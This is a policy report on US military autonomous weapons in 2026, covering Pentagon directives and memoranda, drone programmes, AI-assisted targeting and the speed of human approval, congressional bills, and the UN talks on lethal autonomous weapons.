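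The memorandum also does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". A ban on kill switches is easier to defend than a ban on contractual limits, because a soldier could die if a system shut down in combat. Whether a purely contractual limit gives a company the "capability to prevent use" is debatable, because Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from using a delivered model, only object that the Pentagon had broken the agreement. The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless advised clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order to terminate contracts covers companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If agencies read the order the same way, a supplier that repeatedly refuses to support autonomous weapons risks losing all its national security work.

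Agencies may grant exceptions of up to one year when national security requires them, such as for testing or urgent operations. The head of the agency must report each exception to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that such an exception would let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos.

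## Do current US drone programmes provide for strikes without human approval?

There appears to be no public evidence that any current US drone programme lets drones choose and attack targets without human approval. But there is also little evidence of who will choose the targets in the largest programmes, because officials have mostly described how many drones they want, what the drones will cost and who will manage them. Software already proposes many of the targets that US commanders approve, and critics doubt that people can judge these proposals properly at the speed the military wants.

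### Who selects the targets in each programme

Directive 3000.09 applies to all of these programmes, so a drone that selected its own targets would need senior review unless it was exempt. "Unclear" in the table means officials have published little or nothing on the point.

| Programme | Flying the drone | Recognising targets | Decision to fire | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Partly software | Software on some drones | An operator, on the drones with a public record | Purchases and makers' accounts |
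| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A budget request |
| Drone Dominance | Mostly human pilots so far | Varies by maker | Unclear beyond the trials | Purchasing plans and trials |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | Software | Software and people | A person, according to officials | Prototypes and officials' remarks |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A speech |

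In August 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that it could also hasten those decisions. The drones the Pentagon bought included the Switchblade 600 and the Altius 600. Operators choose the targets for both, although the Altius can carry out a whole attack by itself, according to Just Security. Replicator therefore gave US forces at least one drone that might be able to strike without human approval, but it is not known to have given them permission to use it that way.

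The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator in late 2025. CSIS reports that DAWG started with a budget of $225 million and that the Pentagon then requested roughly $54 billion for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much. Congress must approve the request before DAWG can receive the money. The size of the request does not show whether humans would select the targets, since the money could pay for remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones.

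DAWG has also backed a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for many drones. The wording of an order could then determine the weapon's legal category. An order to attack six specific tanks would keep the drones semi-autonomous, while an order to destroy any armoured vehicles east of a river would make them autonomous weapons.

Drone Dominance is a programme to buy large numbers of small, single-use attack drones. The Pentagon planned to pay about $5,000 each for the first 30,000 and about $2,300 each by the last phase. In the first trials, in early 2026, military operators flew the competing drones, so people were choosing the targets. Later versions could work differently, because a maker can add target-recognition software to a drone that a person now steers.

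There is a strong reason to provide for strikes without human approval. CSIS estimates that in Ukraine it takes three to six people to hit one target with one small piloted drone: a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to order the attack. At that rate, a brigade using 100 drones at once would need 300 to 600 people. Software that flies the drones would remove the need for most of the pilots, but a commander would still choose the targets. A commander who had to approve 100 attacks in ten minutes would have six seconds for each.

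Collaborative combat aircraft are jet-powered drones that the Air Force wants to send into battle beside crewed fighters. Prototypes from two companies, General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in 2025. Software flies the aircraft, and a person gives it tasks. The Pentagon's 2018 roadmap described an armed wingman that would wait for a human decision, and Air Force generals have since spoken of keeping people involved, but neither the roadmap nor the generals' statements bind the service.

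If the pilot of a crewed fighter marks one enemy aircraft and the drone fires a missile at it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the pilot instead tells the drone to clear an area of enemy fighters, the drone needs senior review. A supervised drone that only shoots down missiles heading for the crewed fighter can be exempt from that review, because since 2023 the exemption has covered weapons that defend a crewed aircraft from a distance. A drone that did both would still need review for attacking enemy fighters.

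Some smaller projects might go further. Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech to troops on 30 September 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, it would have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress to establish the command and is aiming for 1 October 2027. Senators have drafted their own provision for a robotics command.

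Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test a way of buying weapons that puts troops in direct contact with engineers and companies. Its leaders are Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own part of the command.

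Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, but Vincent reports nothing from the speech about who would select targets. The word "autonomous" in the command's name does not show this either, since the command would also run drones that people steer. Creating the command would not change the approvals that a weapon needs. But the command could become a powerful advocate for granting them, because a four-star officer would lead it and it would have a stake in showing that its weapons work.

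### What the new targeting doctrine provides for

The Pentagon's guidance on choosing targets is more relevant to strikes without human approval than any of its purchasing programmes. The only public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the department approved a new edition in April 2026 and that Bloomberg obtained internal documents about it. An Air Force newsletter confirms that the joint publication changed, but not what it now contains on AI.

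Bloomberg's report of 25 June quoted a reference to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which the doctrine contrasts with current practice. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a technology company's blog post, concluded that humans had already moved from starting strikes to monitoring them. The quoted words do not support this. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), the Russian state news agency's summary of the same report, describes this change as a future possibility and adds that humans initiate actions under current rules. This cautious reading is more credible because Russian state media have little reason to make US policy look more restrained than it is.

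"Initiates actions" is also vague. It could mean that an AI system turns a camera towards a road, adds a vehicle to a list of proposed targets, or fires. Only firing would be a strike without human approval. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell which the Joint Chiefs meant.

The reason given for the possible change is much the same as in the Air Force's 2009 plan. According to Sputnik's summary, future wars may be so fast, and adversaries so successful with AI, that US forces have to use fully autonomous systems. Wondrasek writes that the doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and cautions against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but offers no ethical guidelines. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said the revision was the product of several years of study.

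The doctrine shows that senior officers now expect they may need systems that act without waiting for human approval while people monitor them. This is stronger evidence than a concept paper, but it concerns future needs, and a drone built on this model would still need senior review.

### Do the counter-drone orders change approvals?

The public contents of Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 5 November 2026 do not change the approvals for automated defences. The memo's pressure for speed would affect borderline weapons, such as an interceptor drone that leaves the base to look for enemy drones before they attack. Officials who think such a drone needs senior review must now record the drawbacks of waiting for it, but nobody has to record the risk of going ahead without that review.

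The way purchasing is organised also makes it easier to adapt defensive drones for attack. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), Hegseth put a single manager in charge of both offensive and defensive uncrewed systems in July. This may well save money, since a drone that rams other drones and a drone that rams trucks can share an airframe, a radio and much of their software. But if a service moves targeting software from the defensive drone to the offensive one, the result counts as a new weapon under the directive, and the defensive drone's exemption does not cover it.

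### How a person can approve too fast to judge

Software can greatly influence who is killed in these programmes even if a human still approves each strike. The main US example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines information from satellites, drones and other sources on a digital map and helps commanders find targets. US forces use it in every regional command, and in March 2026 the Pentagon decided to fund it permanently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

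Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described how commanders approve strikes at a meeting recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. Software may help to discover a target. The staff then nominate it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, decides whether to strike. The staff can check a deliberate target, such as a bridge, well in advance. A dynamic target, such as someone leaving a bunker, turns up during operations, and the whole process may take only a few minutes. Shanahan worried that if commanders press hard for more and more targets, people will start to rubber-stamp them.

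Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the same meeting that US forces had carried out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran with AI assistance in about 38 days, an average of some 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards.

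The pace of the Iran campaign does not prove that target reviews were careless. If 21 analysts each spent eight hours a day checking proposed targets, they would have about ten minutes per target for 1,000 targets a day, but only two minutes for 5,000. Keeping the ten minutes at 5,000 targets would take about 104 analysts. But forces do not strike everything that software processes, and if the same 21 analysts checked only the 342 targets struck each day, they could spend almost half an hour on each. The military has not published how many people carried out the reviews or how long they took.

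On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group in the House of Representatives that can hold hearings but cannot pass bills, heard evidence on military AI. The five witnesses included Feldstein, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendations. She also said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

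More time would not help an analyst who cannot see the evidence behind a target. Suppose software marks a truck as a missile launcher after combining a blurred satellite picture, an intercepted phone call and an old report. An analyst who sees only the mark on the map can judge it no better in ten minutes than in ten seconds, but one who sees all three sources may notice that the report is about a different truck.

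The ability to challenge a proposal also depends on habit and rank. An analyst who has seen 99 good proposals will expect the next to be good, much as Patriot crews learned to trust their software before 2003. A junior officer may hesitate to hold up a strike that a general is waiting for. *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes another danger, that AI systems may draw on data shaped by earlier AI outputs and so reinforce their own assumptions while operations look precise. For example, if software wrongly labels a house as a headquarters and that label enters the database, a later search may treat it as confirmation.

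The testimony was mostly expert opinion, and Mysyshyn's examples came from Ukraine, so it did not establish how often US reviewers miss errors. The best-known report of very quick approvals concerns Israel, whose officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. In the war with Iran, a strike on a school in Minab reportedly killed about 120 children and led to a Pentagon investigation. Maven was in wide use at the time, but that alone does not show that software proposed the school as a target.

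Others think the danger is exaggerated. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that AI has changed how people exercise judgment in the Iran campaign but has not replaced them. Hegseth told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions". But according to a CNN report carried by the Oregon television station KTVZ, the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions without explicitly limiting where they may use AI to make them. So an official can truthfully say that a human approved every strike, even if some approvals took seconds.

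Commanders could keep using the software but slow down the steps that matter. Wondrasek describes proposals by Eli Talbert to separate the analyst who finds a target from the commander who authorises the attack, and to hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. The analyst would also have to explain the choice in one written sentence. These steps would make it harder to agree by reflex, though under fire the written sentence could become a formality too.

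There is pressure to speed up targeting. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reports that the military is developing a tool to give commanders new target options "within seconds", and that there are concerns about how the Pentagon will govern such software. If the options arrive in seconds and the review still takes ten minutes, the reviewer will look like the cause of the delay.

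### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue that the Pentagon is wrong to look for autonomy in the drone itself, because a program on a distant computer may make the decisions. Such a program gathers reports from many sensors, picks a target and sends the closest drone, which only flies where it is directed.

A command program could spot a tank through one drone's camera and order a second drone to hit it. Reviewers who examined only the second drone would find nothing autonomous about it, because it simply attacks the point it receives, yet no person would have selected the tank. To cover such cases, CSIS would define an autonomous weapon as any "agent", in a munition or in the software that commands it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

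The researchers do not want to slow autonomy. They believe that Ukraine and Russia are ahead of the United States in software that coordinates drones, and they want the Pentagon to own such a system and use it in exercises immediately, to gain experience before the next war. Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers. It now handles live video and messages, and keeps friendly drones apart in the air. Maven, a US system, is used for intelligence and targeting, and cannot yet direct thousands of drones in real time. The researchers think that bringing this software under the directive would let the military expand its use while knowing how it behaves and where it fails.

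The directive may already cover the tank example. It defines an autonomous weapon system, and the Pentagon usually takes "weapon system" to include the equipment a weapon needs to work. On that reading, the command program and the drone form one system that selects and attacks targets without an operator. Clearer wording would still help, because a service that buys the program and the drone under separate contracts might not review them together.

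A more serious weakness is that the proposed definition would miss most of the software now in use. Maven proposes targets and a person approves them, so it does not engage anything "without further intervention". CSIS also writes that any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill" would fall within the directive. That wording is much broader and would cover Maven. The difference matters because hasty approval is a problem only in systems that require a person's approval, and the formal definition excludes those systems.

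The broad version also has a drawback, because it would cover programs that translate intercepted messages, predict the weather or plan fuel deliveries, all of which can contribute to a death. If three senior officials had to approve every such program, and approve it again after each substantial update, the reviews would either block useful software or become as hurried as the target approvals they are supposed to prevent. A workable rule might cover only software that nominates, ranks or assigns targets, and require tests of how well people catch its mistakes.

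Just Security disagrees with CSIS about how much needs to change, and thinks the present definitions need clarifying, not replacing. But it accepts that they fit poorly with AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, and with networks in which no single weapon makes the decision. A House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

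### Has a US drone already struck without human target selection?

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a US drone strike in which software rather than a person selected the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said humans make the final decisions on strikes in the Iran war. Feldstein told the Council on Foreign Relations meeting that AI-controlled swarms had not appeared in that war by about June 2026.

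US forces used LUCAS, a new single-use attack drone, against Iran. The military had described it as able to operate autonomously, but that may mean only that it flies itself to coordinates an officer has chosen, so the description is not evidence that LUCAS selected its own targets.

The record of the September hearing included an August New York Times report about a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians. The report suggests that such strikes are now technically possible, but it is not evidence about US drones.

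Most of the records that would show whether a person approved a strike are secret. They include the drone's software mode, the time its link failed and the log of what its operator selected. Investigators at the site of a strike can identify a warhead from its fragments, but they cannot tell from these who chose the target. The military holds the rest of the evidence, and getting even basic facts can take outside pressure. Bahrain, for example, acknowledged a Patriot's part in the March explosion only after reporters asked.

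What US forces are permitted to do is also secret. The Pentagon does not comment on individual senior reviews, the new targeting doctrine is unpublished, and the rules of engagement for current operations are classified.

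## Would the laws and treaties now proposed forbid autonomous strikes?

The proposals that have got furthest in Congress and at the United Nations would not forbid drones that choose and attack targets without human approval. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for such weapons, and in November a UN conference agreed to two more years of talks. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons except for certain defences, but it is not law. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed giving a person at least five seconds to decide before each autonomous attack.

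| Proposal | A drone that picks a tank by itself | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's rules | Allowed after review, with a way to stop it | The present exemption probably survives |
| House bill | Up to the Pentagon | Up to the Pentagon |
| Gillibrand's bill | Banned | Exceptions for local defence and for shooting down surface-to-air missiles |
| Five-second proposal | Allowed after a delay, or with a commander's waiver | "Time-critical defensive systems" need not wait |
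| US Political Declaration of 2023 (voluntary) | Allowed | No separate rule |
| UN mandate of November 2026 | Not settled | Not settled |

Even a law that copied Directive 3000.09 word for word would limit the Pentagon more than the directive does. The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite the directive, and the Deputy Secretary can waive its senior review. They could not rewrite a statute, and they could waive the review only if Congress had written a waiver into the law. A Secretary who wanted to drop the review would have to persuade Congress first.

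A law against autonomous strikes would be hard to enforce. Congress can withhold money from a programme that breaks the law, but only if it learns of the breach, and most records of who chose a target are secret. When signing defence bills, presidents have also claimed that some limits on the military intrude on their powers as commander in chief.

### The Senate committee's rules

The committee put its rules into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules, which largely follow a bill that two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June. According to Arms Control Today, the committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

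The rules repeat the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spell out more of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, with enough data to monitor it, and to intervene or end its attack. The weapon would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

A drone that picks a tank to attack while an operator watches could meet all these requirements. The operator must have a way to stop the drone but does not have to approve the attack.

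It is less clear whether the rules would allow a drone with no radio link. Nobody can supervise such a drone or take manual control in flight, so on a strict reading the committee would forbid an attack that the directive lets officials approve. On a looser reading, a timer that ends the search after an hour would count as a means of termination. The Pentagon would have good reason to prefer the looser reading, because one of the main military arguments for autonomous drones is that they can keep working when radio links are jammed.

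The committee also wants commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. Like Hicks's 2023 promise, this wording would not require a person to approve each strike.

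The records could be more useful than the general standards. If a drone hit a bus, investigators could check what its camera recorded, whether the software had labelled the bus a tank, and whether its communications link was working. They might still not learn why the software made the mistake, because a neural network learns from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. A single-use drone would also destroy its log on impact, and jamming might prevent it from transmitting the data first.

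The committee would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a missile battery produced ten false tracks in a year and its crew caught nine of them, investigators of the one accident might never hear about the other nine, but the repository should contain all ten.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Yet the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

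The proposed rules would write the existing senior review into law. Arms Control Today does not mention whether the exemption for self-defence would survive. If Congress codified the review as it stands, it would presumably keep the exemption, which is part of the test for which weapons need review. If Congress codified the three officials' approval without the exemptions, a new gun for shooting down missiles would need the same approval as a drone that hunts tanks.

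The rules contain one outright ban, on using autonomy or AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Even a launch in response to a nuclear attack would therefore need a human decision. The rules would still let software help choose the targets of a nuclear strike, which Gillibrand's bill would prohibit.

A separate section, from a bill by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study how using AI affects essential military skills. The study is relevant to supervision because operators need skill to question a computer, as Hawley argued about the Patriot crews.

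### The House text and the separate bills

The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter set of provisions on 5 June. They would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but would leave the details to the department. The Pentagon could therefore obey the law without requiring that an operator be able to stop every drone, as long as it had considered doing so. It could also widen or narrow the exemption for self-defence.

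Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced their own bills around the same time. The Senate committee's text includes much of the one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly had wanted to write the 2023 policy into law, which suggests he would keep its exemption for defensive weapons.

Gillibrand's bill sets a ban with exceptions, so a military service would have to show that a drone fits one of them. Under the Senate committee's rules, the service could instead ask the three officials to approve the drone. The difference would matter most for a drone that chooses by itself to strike the launcher firing at it. Her bill would forbid this, while the committee appears not to have changed how the directive treats it.

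Senators Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff also introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Today reports that the Democrats' separate proposals had more specific protections against domestic surveillance than the committee's text, but it does not describe how Slotkin's or Schiff's bill would treat self-defence.

### Where the act stands in December 2026

The act was not yet law on 8 December 2026. The Senate committee had reported its bill on 16 June, and the House had passed its own on 22 July. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged lawmakers to include strong limits on military AI.

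On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. The House released a version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Both chambers must pass the same text before the President can sign it. The senators' announcement does not list the bill's contents, so it does not show whether the June rules on autonomous weapons were kept in the negotiated text.

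Lawmakers do want more automated defence. The procurement part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. "Kinetic" means using physical force, such as bullets or missiles, rather than only jamming. The section's heading does not specify whether a person would have to approve each shot.

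### What could an operator check in five seconds?

The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation would require by law at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive this minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

The group argues that people need about three seconds to understand a situation even minimally, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to take in the traffic around them. The drivers had to notice where the other cars were, which is probably easier than deciding whether a blurred vehicle on a screen belongs to the enemy.

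In five seconds, an operator could look at one clear image, see that the object has a turret and a gun, and check on a map that it is inside the permitted area. The operator might notice a person standing beside it, but would not have time to ask a nearby unit whether the tank is theirs or to compare the picture with yesterday's intelligence.

Americans for Responsible Innovation says five seconds is a minimum and does not guarantee good oversight. It also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents of 2003, cannot properly assess and override the computer's recommendation. By that reasoning, five seconds would often be too short.

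More time alone would not be enough either, since the officer on the Vincennes had minutes to check the airliner's altitude but did not. The group accepts that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the software.

The delay would make little difference in most attacks. In five seconds, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 140 m and can usually circle back, while a tank moving at 30 km/h travels about 40 m. But a missile can cross a Phalanx gun's whole effective range in that time, so an exception for such guns is necessary.

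The effect on attacks would depend on details that the proposal leaves open:

- **What silence means.** If the drone fires after five seconds unless somebody objects, nobody has approved the strike. The group wants human approval to be the normal arrangement, so a law would have to specify that no answer means no attack.
- **When the clock starts.** If the picture takes a second to reach the operator and the reply takes a second to return, only three of the five seconds are left.
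- **How many decisions may overlap.** If twelve drones ask one operator about twelve tanks at once, the operator has less than half a second for each.

The exclusion for "time-critical defensive systems" would be easy to stretch, because the group does not define the term further. A launcher about to drive into a tunnel is a time-critical target, and a service could describe attacking it as defending the drones overhead. Gordon Johnson's imagined robot that shoots back at a gunman also seems to qualify, although the Pentagon's current exemption does not cover it.

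The exclusion also applies to systems rather than particular uses. If a military service bought a missile launcher to protect an airfield and later sent it to hunt aircraft, it could argue that the launcher was still a defensive system. Congress would hear about waivers but not necessarily about excluded weapons, so the service would have a reason to claim the exclusion instead of seeking a waiver. A safer exclusion would cover a weapon only when it is shooting at something already on its way to a protected place, and only while an operator can stop the weapon.

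The group's other recommendation avoids the problem of timing because it applies before the Pentagon awards a contract. A company would have to document what data it had used to train its software, how the software fails and where the military should not use it. The group gives the example of Maven, whose image-recognition software was trained mostly on images from the Middle East. It was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until the developers added images from there. A commander who had known this could have planned for it, whereas an operator with five seconds might see only a wrong answer displayed with high confidence.

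### The US Political Declaration of 2023

The United States has preferred voluntary rules at the international level. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published a revised version that November. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

Those states pledge to use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their working lives. They also promise safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and bans no type of weapon. A drone that had passed the Pentagon's senior review could select its own targets without violating the declaration.

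### The draft rules at the UN

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, and they have not adopted one since 2003.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. The Dutch chair then revised a draft from session to session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

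The United States and Russia had first removed several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, citing the same Washington Post investigation, reported that diplomats also deleted a reference to ethics and wording that required the weapons to work in "predictable" and "reliable" ways. The Post based its account on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

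Requiring human review of each target before a strike would have come close to forbidding autonomous strikes. Read literally, the requirement would also have applied to Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode, so the United States had a practical reason to object. That reason does not explain the other deletions, since the Pentagon's own directive calls for weapons that perform as expected and suit its ethical principles. One possible explanation is that the Pentagon can change its directive on its own, but would need other countries' agreement to change an international text.

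### The review conference of November 2026

On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement, and nine abstained. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, notes that their proposal contained no specific prohibitions, so it left open how a protocol would treat self-defence. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately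 understand, predict or control. These bans would normally allow a well-tested gun that shoots down missiles, but not a robot that fires back at a gunman.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday the 21st. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

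Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the draft mandate became weaker on the last night. At about 2 a.m., it would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. He attributes these final changes to Russian objections, so it is hard to tell whether the United States alone would have blocked the stronger wording.

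The experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty. The Red Cross, which wants binding limits on autonomous weapons, regretted the result.

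A binding protocol would apply to the United States only if it chose to join, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere without a US veto, as other countries did in 1997 with the treaty banning anti-personnel land mines, which the United States never joined. If it also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, that treaty would not forbid American strikes, although allies that had signed it might refuse to take part in them or to host the drones.
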